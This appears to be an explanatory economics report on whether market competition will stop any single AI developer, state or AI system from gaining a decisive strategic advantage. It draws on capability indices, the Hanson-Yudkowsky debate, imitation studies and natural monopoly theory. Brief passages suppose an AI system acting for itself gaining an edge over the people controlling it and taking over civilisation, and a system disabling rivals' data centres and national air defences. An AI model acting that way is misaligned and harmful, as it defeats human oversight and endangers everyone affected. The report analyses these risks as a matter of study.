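# Will competition keep any single AI developer from gaining a decisive lead?

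## What the expectation says and how it could be wrong

Frontier developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot follow some months behind. Many economists expect competition to keep any one developer's advantage small and temporary. For example, when OpenAI's o1 model came out in December 2024, it scored higher than any other model on an index of general capability that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it at the end of March 2025. By Epoch's count, o1's lead was the second-longest since 2023, after that of OpenAI's GPT-4, which lasted about a year.

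A forecast like this one is a prior, meaning an expectation that a person draws from a class of past cases before looking closely at the current one. Here the past cases are industries. When one carmaker, chipmaker or phone maker jumped ahead, its rivals usually took the product apart, hired some of the engineers and sold something similar for less. The prior is only as good as the match between those industries and AI. Other classes of cases give other priors. For example, Google has held most of the internet search market for two decades, and the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years.

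Bayes' rule updates the odds of a hypothesis by multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose someone gives odds of 1 to 19, or 5%, that one developer will pull away for good, and then sees the leader's margin widen for a year. If such a year is three times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%.

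The same rule explains why the many changes of leader since 2023 are weaker evidence against a breakaway than they seem. People who expect a breakaway mostly expect it after AI systems take over AI research, so they are not surprised to see rivals trade places before then. Because both sides predicted these changes, the changes hardly affect which side is more likely to be right.

### Three claims that can fail separately

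The expectation combines three claims: the best developer is only a little ahead of the next, whoever is ahead soon loses the lead, and no developer can turn its lead into domination over everyone else.

A large lead can be brief, as o1's was. In Epoch AI's table, the best model from any other company at the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash, trailed o1 by about half a year of progress, measured at the pace since then. That lead was gone in a little over three months. A developer could also stay very slightly ahead for years.

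A developer could achieve domination with a small lead that would otherwise have been brief. For example, a developer one month ahead of its rival might have a system that finds a way to shut down the rival's data centres and the air defences of every major state, and use that method in the first week. A large and lasting advantage may also give its holder little control. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. Iraq is a debatable example, since the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein's government, but Vietnam and Afghanistan support the point.

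### Decisive strategic advantage and market power

The claim about domination rules out what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he argues that one AI project might outrun all the others, he defines it as a technological and other superiority large enough to allow "complete world domination". How much superiority that takes depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because the holder might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. For example, Russia and the United States can destroy each other's cities, but neither governs the other.

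Writers on AI policy often use looser terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2024 of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's term. But Amodei's phrase, at least, seems weaker, because a country could be sure of winning a war against China and still be unable to dictate how China governs itself.

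Market power is much more modest than a decisive lead. A firm has market power when it can keep its prices above the competitive level without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. A monopolist has a great deal of market power but is still subject to government. Standard Oil once refined most of America's oil, and the US Supreme Court broke it up in 1911.

Frontier developers may not have much market power at the moment. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 at a lower price than its predecessor, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often a short word), as Mediasat reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same $8 and $40, a 20% cut from the previous Astra, according to its announcement, *Introducing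 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But even if AI companies undercut each other every month, a government or an AI system could still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

It therefore matters whether the advantage would belong to a company, a state or an AI system acting for itself, because evidence about one may not apply to another. Companies have traded the top place several times since 2023. Yet every model that set a new best score in Epoch AI's table, up to June 2026, came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Epoch lists all three as American. By this record, the United States has held a long lead over other countries, even though leads between companies have been short. States also have powers that companies lack, since a government can tax, merge or seize the developers on its soil and has an army.

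An AI system acting for itself would need an edge over the people and institutions trying to control it, which it could have even if its developer had no lead over other developers. Mateusz makes the related point that an AI system might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation without being able to reliably shift world politics in favour of either the United States or China.

### What goes into a frontier model

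A model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, computers adjust those numbers step by step, at first so that the network gets better at predicting huge quantities of text and later so that it gets better at completing tasks. Developers need four things for this:

- compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips, for training and running the model;
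- algorithms, the methods for designing the network and adjusting its numbers;
- data, from which the network learns;
- staff who know how to make all of it work at scale.

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. More compute usually gives a better model, but compute alone does not determine how models rank. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took little more than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. It scores far higher, so the improvement must have come from the other inputs. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scores lower than OpenAI's GPT-5 but may have taken more than seven times as much training compute, though Epoch marks its estimates for both models as speculative.

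A follower does not have to produce every input itself, because it can use spillovers, which are knowledge that one developer produces and its rivals get without paying for it in full. Spillovers come from published papers, engineers who change jobs, and even product launches, which show rivals that something is possible and worth attempting.

Two further channels are more specific to AI. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, though some developers attach conditions to their use. A closed model's parameters stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers send in text and get text back.

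Distillation also works on closed models. To distill a model, usually one stronger than its own, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. At Fable 5.2's list price, a billion tokens of answers would cost a rival $40,000 plus the cost of the questions, far less than a frontier training run. Anthropic has strengthened its safeguards against distillation, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

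### Measuring a lead in points and in months

Single tests are a poor guide to who is ahead. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI then reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. The two scores were not quite comparable. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

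The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces this problem by combining scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others by comparing the scores of models tested on several of them. A model gets a higher ECI score for doing well on harder benchmarks. The method also allows comparisons over long periods, because a new benchmark can replace an old one that models have nearly solved.

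The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. A ten-point step is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch compared the index with the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of that horizon, so one point would mean tasks about 15% longer.

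Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. A one-month lead is therefore hard to detect. When Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro for first place in June 2026, it scored 162.5 against 161.7, and the 90% confidence interval on Fable's score ran from 159.3 to 165.8. Developers can also tune their models to particular benchmarks. The index can miss a model that a developer keeps to itself, because Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

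A lead in points can grow while the lead in months stays the same. The lead in points is the gap between two scores on the same day, and the lead in months is the time since any model first reached the follower's current score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151, about 7.5 points behind the best model's 158.6. The best score had first passed 151 in November 2025, so Kimi was five months behind. Three days after Kimi came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap in points grew to almost 11 while the gap in months stayed at five.

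Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the leaders by an average of four months and eight points, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months, so the two figures are not interchangeable. Developers tend to give the gap in months. DeepSeek, for example, put its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

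Whether a lead is measured in months or points matters most if progress speeds up. At the present rate, a three-month lead is about 3.5 points. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be 35 points, nearly the whole gap between GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). A lead could therefore stay as short as the expectation predicts while giving its holder a far larger advantage in capability.

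### Three features that might break the pattern

People who doubt that AI will follow the usual course of competition point to concentrated compute, fast self-improvement and secrecy. If only one or two organisations can pay for the chips and electricity the next model needs, rivals may know how to catch up but be unable to. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, the leader's progress may accelerate before anyone else's does. OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first of its public models to get that rating, as InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A developer that keeps its best models and methods in-house leaves rivals much less to copy or distil, and they may not know how far behind they are.

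## The economists' case that leads stay small and short

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that no single AI project is likely to outgrow the rest of the world. That year he debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought that a self-improving AI could do it very quickly. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected their blog posts as a book. ("Foom" is their word for the sudden takeoff.)

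Hanson opened by imagining a company, UberTool, that asks an investor for money. UberTool has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use them to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

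The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was decades early with the right idea, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a big community of people who make and use the tools.

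### Innovation in many small pieces

Hanson gave the argument in more detail in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In his view, intelligence is just the ability to do many mental tasks well, and each task uses many separate mental modules. A generally capable system would need thousands of good modules, so improving one of them would raise its overall performance only slightly. To get far ahead, a project would have to make thousands of improvements faster than everyone else put together. Hanson compared expecting one project to invent superintelligence with imagining, in the year 1000, that a blacksmith could forge "an industry" and make a city bow down before it.

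The world economy takes about 15 years to double. A project that started with a millionth of the world's output would need 20 more doublings than everyone else to catch up, or about one a day to do it in three weeks. Hanson accepts that better software can make it easier to write still better software. But if the project sells its software, the rest of the world's research speeds up nearly as much, and if it refuses to sell, it gives up the revenue it needs to grow.

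In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson supported his view that progress comes in small pieces by saying that the most cited papers in every academic field account for a fairly small share of all citations. He also pointed to records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement. Citations are a weak measure, though, because they show how researchers gave credit. A method that doubled the performance of every AI model might get only a few times as many citations as one that added 5%.

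Large language models are a harder problem for the argument. In *Foom Update*, a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson granted that these systems used fairly simple designs yet did well on an impressively wide range of tasks. They are closer to a few big pieces than to thousands of hand-made modules. However, the most important piece, a network design called the transformer, did not give its inventors a lasting lead. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Hanson also noted that the best systems in 2022 were not much better than the second and third best.

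His forecasts of timing look worse. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and progress since then has been much faster than that forecast implied. But progress can be fast without being concentrated in one place, so someone can reject his dates and still accept his view of leads.

Hanson has said that two very large jumps in a row, for example, would change his mind. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he added that he would also change his mind if citations in AI research were unusually concentrated on a few papers.

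### Clustering and leapfrogging

In 2023 Hanson pointed to the existing AI market, writing that "the best AIs in each area have many similarly able competitors". He expected law and competition to push their makers towards giving customers what they want. *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, quotes the passage and calls his essay "common sense throughout". Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, writes that blog with a colleague. An earlier post on the economics site Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson more conditionally, arguing that superintelligence might never come, but that if it did, it would come gradually and in many places.

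David Sacks made the best-known statement of this view in August 2025, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Sacks, a technology investor, was then the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. He wrote that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept leapfrogging each other, and each model was developing its own strengths, such as coding or mathematics. "Doomers", he said, had instead expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind. He added that five American companies were competing at the frontier and that open models offered 80 to 90% of the capability for 10 to 20% of the cost.

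Sacks quoted Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur and investor, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant system. Cowen reprinted the whole post on Marginal Revolution under the title *David Sacks is correct*. He added that he was pleased with GPT-5 but that it counted against the extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian.

Sacks was more cautious than the title of Cowen's post suggests. He wrote that "the AI race is highly dynamic so this could change", and he thought the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. His claim that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff was less careful. Leapfrogging is evidence only that no takeoff had begun by August 2025, and few people thought one had.

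In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a blind test of front-end coding. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that Sacks called this concerning and warned that the United States could lose the AI race by regulating too much. His 2025 post would lead one to expect this kind of catching up, but his warning is harder to reconcile with it, because losing a race matters much less if whoever is ahead soon loses the lead.

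Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Harvard Gazette in September 2026 that he doesn't think the AI race has "a finish line" (Sweet, 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*). He compares frontier models to cars that go 300, 400 and then 500 miles an hour, a difference that matters to racing drivers but not to most people. If AI is like this, fewer and fewer customers will need the best model, though Furman makes an exception for national security.

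### How competition closes a gap

In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best firm gets ahead of the others. The gap is wider when past wins help a firm win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is narrower when firms buy inputs from each other, share technical standards and can find out what their rivals are doing. Economists usually expect five mechanisms to narrow the gap.

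A developer with the only good model can charge a high price for it. Investors see from its profits what a second good model might earn, so they fund a rival, which cuts the price to win customers. Rivals keep entering until the expected profit no longer covers the cost of training another model. This works only if customers are willing to switch. Furman points out that people had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas one person can use ChatGPT while another uses Claude. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, by Goldstein and Salib (2026), describes a less direct network effect proposed by other economists. More users supply more training data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib do not think that this or anything else makes AI a natural monopoly.

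In February 2026 Furman wrote a New York Times article on this rivalry, *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong*. According to the passage in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month after three years of improvements, and the price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, or about 70% a year. Some of that fall would probably have happened without competition, since better chips and algorithms also cut a monopolist's costs.

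Imitators can avoid an inventor's failed attempts. If a developer tries ten ways of training a model and one works, a rival that learns which one it was can skip the other nine. Furman expects Chinese and American developers to copy each other's discoveries.

Companies rarely publish their failed experiments, but engineers who change employers take that knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Both companies are based in California, which does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Furman contrasts the movement of staff between AI companies with an earlier period in Silicon Valley, when big employers agreed not to poach each other's workers.

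Nvidia sells AI chips to many competing developers. When it improves a chip to suit one of them, the others can usually buy the same chip. Nvidia also has reason to want several large customers, because a single one could force down its prices. But when chips are scarce, the richest developer can outbid the rest, and a shared supplier may widen the gap.

**Specialisation and trade.** Suppose one day of compute lets the leader's AI write 100 programs or design 10 machine parts, and lets a follower's write 10 programs or design 5 parts. The leader is better at both, but it gives up ten programs for each part it designs, while the follower gives up only two. Both gain if the follower designs the parts and sells them to the leader for five programs each. The follower then earns money and gets the leader's programs, which it can study.

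Hanson relies heavily on this last mechanism. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he says that an AI could gain a decisive advantage only if it did not need to trade or cooperate with anyone in any area. Early humans did not need to trade with other species, and those species could not copy them. He says Europe never gained a decisive advantage in the Industrial Revolution because Europeans needed to trade, which spread their inventions.

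The European example seems weaker than Hanson suggests. Britain traded with India but also ruled it, and by 1914 European states governed most of Africa and much of Asia. No single European state ruled the others, and Japan industrialised within a few decades, so copying did keep several great powers roughly level, but it came too late for many other countries.

### A small model of the gap

A simple equation shows how much depends on the speed of copying. Let *g* be the leader's lead in points on a capability index. Let *a* be the points a year that the leader gains through its own research, and *b* the points that the follower gains through its own. The follower also gains from spillovers, at a rate *s* times the gap, because the further behind it is, the more there is to copy. The gap then changes each year by

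*a* − *b* − *s* × *g*

and settles where this is zero, at *g* = (*a* − *b*) / *s*.

In an invented example, the leader gains 15 points a year, while the follower gains 8 on its own plus 1 from spillovers for each point of the gap between them. If the gap is 3 points, the follower gains 8 + 3 = 11 points a year and falls further behind. If the gap is 10 points, the follower gains 18 a year and catches up a little. At 7 points, both gain 15 a year and the gap stays the same. The leader gains 7 points in about half a year, so its lead is about half a year.

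If only the spillover rate changes, to 0.25, the gap settles at 28 points, or nearly two years. With no spillovers, it would keep growing by 7 points a year.

The rate also determines how long a breakthrough matters. If a breakthrough gives the leader an extra 10 points, half of that extra lead is gone after about eight months at a rate of 1, or almost three years at a rate of 0.25.

In this model, spillovers keep a lead small but do not end it, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. To overtake the leader, the follower must sometimes do its own research faster, perhaps because it has a good idea or finishes a training run first. The clustering and leapfrogging that Sacks describes therefore need somewhat different explanations.

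A small gap also doesn't prove that spillovers are fast. A 7-point gap could come from speeds of 15 and 8 with a spillover rate of 1, or from speeds of 15 and 13.25 with a rate of 0.25. In the second case, the developers are close mainly because they are about equally good at research. If one of them got much better at research, or the others ran out of money, the gap would grow to several times what it would be with fast spillovers. The similar scores that Sacks described in 2025 fit both cases.

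The equation also assumes that being ahead does not speed up the leader's research. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in the spring of 2026 that no AI company had yet shown it could turn its lead into faster progress. If a company could do that, the gap could keep growing despite the spillovers.

### How quickly rivals caught up in other industries

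In a survey published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals learned what they were doing. Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something, and they generally had detailed information within about a year about how a new product or process worked.

Competitors who know how a product works still have to spend time and money to copy it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner compared the cost of inventing 48 products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery with the cost of imitating them. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Competitors imitated about 60% of the successful patented innovations within four years. If the same cost ratio held for AI, matching a $10 billion project would still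 cost about $6.5 billion.

How fast firms imitate an innovation depends partly on how much it costs them. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) studied twelve innovations in four industries and found that firms took up a new technique faster when it was more profitable and required a smaller investment. AI may be profitable to imitate, but the investment is very large.

Citations suggest that knowledge spreads between firms more slowly than Mansfield's survey indicated. According to *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, scientific findings most often took 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another, and technology took 4.8 years.

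In the gap model, an average delay of one year corresponds to a spillover rate of 1, and the gap would settle at 7 points with the same invented research speeds as before. An average delay of 4.8 years corresponds to a rate of about 0.2 and a gap of about 34 points. This conversion is crude, since a firm may cite an idea long after first learning of it. Still, someone who accepts all of this evidence could expect either a half-year lead or a lead of more than two years.

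Semiconductors are a closer comparison to AI. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied makers of seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Each time a firm's experience doubled, its production costs fell by about 20%. A firm learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip another firm made.

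Even at that ratio, a small firm learns more from other firms' production than from its own. If a firm makes a tenth of the world's chips, the others make nine times as many, so at a third of the value per chip it learns three times as much from their production as from its own. A firm that makes half the world's chips learns only a third as much from others' production as from its own. Irwin and Klenow also found that firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and that experience with one generation of chips usually gave little help with the next.

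Profits are a more indirect measure of how long an advantage lasts. If competition quickly removed every advantage, unusually profitable firms would soon earn average profits. Dennis Mueller, in *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), followed several hundred large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. High profits fell towards the average, but the firms that were most profitable at the start still tended to be more profitable than average more than two decades later. A strong brand can also keep a firm profitable, though, so lasting profits do not show that a firm's technology stayed ahead.

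### Whether these industries are a good comparison

A year was a short time for the firms Mansfield surveyed, because a chemical process or a machine could sell for a decade or more, but it is a long time in AI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a rival one year behind trails the leader by more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. Knowledge may spread faster in AI, since software is easy to copy and researchers often publish within weeks. But it would have to spread much faster for leads to stay as small, relative to progress, as they were in older industries.

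The memory chip makers also started nearly afresh with each generation, so a follower had a new chance to catch up every few years. AI developers keep their code, training data and experimental results from one model to the next. A lead in AI will therefore probably last longer than a lead in memory chips did, unless a new method makes the old work obsolete.

The Dutch company ASML is an exception to the claim that leads are short. It is the only firm that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. It has sold them for years and the basic science is public, yet its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, have not produced a competing machine. But ASML's case also supports Hanson's view that a firm has trouble dominating others it depends on. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and the Dutch government decides which machines it may export to China.

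Hanson also makes the broadest comparison, with the whole of economic history. In a March 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that ventures and innovations have always been small compared to the world economy. He accepts that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from one underlying innovation, but says that large parts of the world grew together each time. For one small AI venture to outgrow everyone else, he says, it would have to keep rivals from using its key innovation while it grew.

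Three cases are a very small sample, and in the first of them the other primates fared badly. Hanson's explanation is that they could neither copy humans nor trade with them, while most human societies could do both with the first farmers and industrialists. AI companies can copy each other today partly because they sell access to their best models, and the firms in Mansfield's studies likewise sold products that a rival could buy and take apart. A developer that used its best model only for its own research would fall outside the cases these studies covered.

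## The economists' case that AI will be held by a few firms

Boeing and Airbus have built nearly all of the world's large passenger jets since the late 1990s, even though air travel has roughly tripled in that time. Economists have several explanations for why a few firms dominate industries like this one, and most could apply to AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) applies some of them to the market for large AI models and finds fierce competition, but also strong forces that could end it.

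### High fixed costs

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Suppose training a model costs $5 billion, and answering all the world's questions with it costs another $2 billion. One developer can serve everyone for $7 billion, while two developers who each train a model and split the customers spend $12 billion in total. If they also compete on price, they may push prices down to the cost of answering questions, and then neither recovers the $5 billion it spent on training. A second developer that expects this will stay out of the market.

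High fixed costs do not keep rivals out if the market is large enough. Goldstein and Salib suggest that GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train and that ChatGPT costs perhaps $5 billion a year to run, compared with more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On those figures, a rival that took half the customers would take in $6.5 billion and spend $3.5 billion, so it would make a profit even though two firms would spend more in total than one.

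However, the $1 billion figure probably excludes most of the spending on research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib accept that frontier developers lose a lot of money, mainly because they invest heavily in research and growth. If a developer has to keep up that research to have a competitive model next year, the research is a fixed cost too, and the market has room for fewer firms than Goldstein and Salib's figures imply.

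### Costs that rise with the market

John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why a growing market may not attract more firms. If every firm pays the same fixed sum to enter, a bigger market has room for more of them. But in some industries a firm can win customers from its rivals by spending more on research or advertising. A bigger market makes this spending more worthwhile, and rivals have to match it, so the cost of competing rises with the market. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost, because firms choose how much to spend and can't get the money back.

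Suppose AI customers bring in $20 billion a year after running costs, and a developer must spend $5 billion a year to have a competitive model. Four developers can survive. If the market grows tenfold and the cost stays at $5 billion, forty can survive. But if the best model wins most of the customers, developers may raise their spending to $50 billion each, and still only four can survive.

This works only if the same spending attracts customers across most of the market. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton described the makers of flowmeters, which measure how fast a liquid moves through a pipe. These firms spend heavily on research, but there are many of them because users need different kinds of meter, and improving one kind wins few customers from the others.

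The AI market resembles the market for jets more than the market for flowmeters as long as one general model is best at most tasks. More developers could survive if one led in coding and another in drug design, or if Furman is right that most customers will stop needing the best model.

### Whether a leader outbids its challengers

A leader may also be able to buy whatever a challenger needs. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery compared what a monopolist and a newcomer would each pay for a new technology. Suppose the monopolist earns $10 billion a year, and each firm would earn $3 billion if the newcomer entered. The newcomer would pay up to $3 billion a year for the technology, but the monopolist can outbid it because it would lose $7 billion a year if the newcomer got the technology.

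The monopolist's advantage disappears if there are many ways to enter. If five newcomers could each bid for a different technology, the monopolist would have to pay at least $3 billion for each, or $15 billion in total, to protect a profit of $10 billion.

Kenneth Arrow had reached the opposite conclusion in 1962. If the monopolist invents a product that would earn $12 billion, it gains only $2 billion, because the new product replaces one that already earns $10 billion. A newcomer with the same invention gains up to $12 billion, so it has more reason to do the research. But Arrow's monopolist faces no threat of a rival inventing the product first, and in Gilbert and Newbery's auction that threat is why the monopolist bids.

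Jennifer Reinganum combined the two ideas in a 1983 model of a race in which nobody knows when the invention will come. If the invention is good enough to take over the whole market, the monopolist spends less than its challenger, because each month of delay brings it another month of the old profits. The challenger is therefore more likely to win.

Google's early record with language models fits Arrow and Reinganum better than Gilbert and Newbery. Google had the transformer first and far more money and computers than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. One likely reason is that chatbots take away searches that Google sells advertisements beside. Today's leading developers have less to lose by replacing their own models early, because a model loses much of its value within about a year even if its developer doesn't replace it.

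Some deals look more like Gilbert and Newbery's auction, except that none of the buyers had a monopoly to protect. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that trained its own models, and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the start-ups had realised that training costs were rising too fast for so many firms to survive.

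### Learning from users

Experience can protect a leader too. Irwin and Klenow found that the cost of making memory chips fell 20% with each doubling of experience. At that rate, if firms learned nothing from one another, a firm with eight times its rival's experience would have about half its rival's costs. It could charge less, sell more and get further ahead.

AI developers may gain something similar from the data their users supply. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which several developers can coexist unless data from use improves the product enough, relative to how fast that data goes out of date. Above that threshold, the industry tips towards natural monopoly. The paper predicts that AI will cross the threshold as developers rely more on human feedback and on synthetic data, which AI models generate. This prediction is based on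 the paper's assumptions, not on measurement, and synthetic data is an odd example because a developer can generate it without any users.

There are good reasons to doubt that user data matters this much. Korinek and Vipra say it is not the main source of improvement, and cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm can benefit more than the leader if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before. Goldstein and Salib add that developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. This depends more on having engineers who can build good practice problems than on having a large user base. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* likewise calls the fear of a data monopoly overstated.

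### A race between costs and revenue

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the market. A year later, 14 companies had models that outscored the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote each. The best model had only about a 52% chance of beating the second-best. OpenAI had cut the price of generating text by 92% in under 18 months, and the leading developers were barely covering their running costs.

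Korinek and Vipra nevertheless warn that AI could follow the path of the digital platforms of the early 2000s. In many of those markets, the hope of monopoly profits led to years of rapid entry and heavy losses before most firms gave up. The few that remained then earned monopoly profits.

Whether this happens to AI depends on which grows faster, training costs or revenue. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models grew about threefold a year. Suppose the market brings in $60 billion a year after running costs and a competitive model costs $10 billion a year, so six developers can survive. If costs triple each year while the market only doubles, four developers can survive after one year and two after two years. If both triple, six can still survive. Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know which will grow faster.

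Korinek and Vipra conclude that the market tends strongly towards concentration, though they leave open whether one firm will win. The abstract of the published version (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) goes slightly further than the working paper's and mentions "natural monopolies in the future".

In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk examined whether the market is a natural monopoly. They looked for five features: products that are much the same, economies of scale, costs that a firm cannot recover, network effects, and economies of scope, which make it cheaper to produce several products together than separately. They classed data, research and the compute for training as fixed costs, and the compute for answering users as a less significant, variable cost. They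 also expected barriers to entry to rise if large developers and the owners of compute joined together.

AI models clearly have economies of scope, since one model can both write code and plan a holiday. But the report's division of costs may already be out of date. By Goldstein and Salib's figures, OpenAI spends about five times as much on running ChatGPT as it spent on training GPT-5. Running costs grow with the number of customers, so the larger their share of total costs, the less a single large supplier saves.

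### How concentrated the industry is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A market with only one firm has an index of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is 3.3 in this example. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

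Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for each stage of the AI supply chain:

| Market | Period | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, by provider | July 2026 | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure, by company | 2025 | 1,410 |
| Frontier models released, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 |
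| Advanced packaging of AI chips, by company | 2025 | 8,100 |

A concentration index of 490 is about what a market split equally among 20 developers would have. But it was calculated from a list of 164 models released in 2025, in which a model that few people use counts as much as GPT-5. Only three companies have made models that set a new best score on Epoch AI's index since 2023, so the concentration index would be at least 3,333 if only those models counted.

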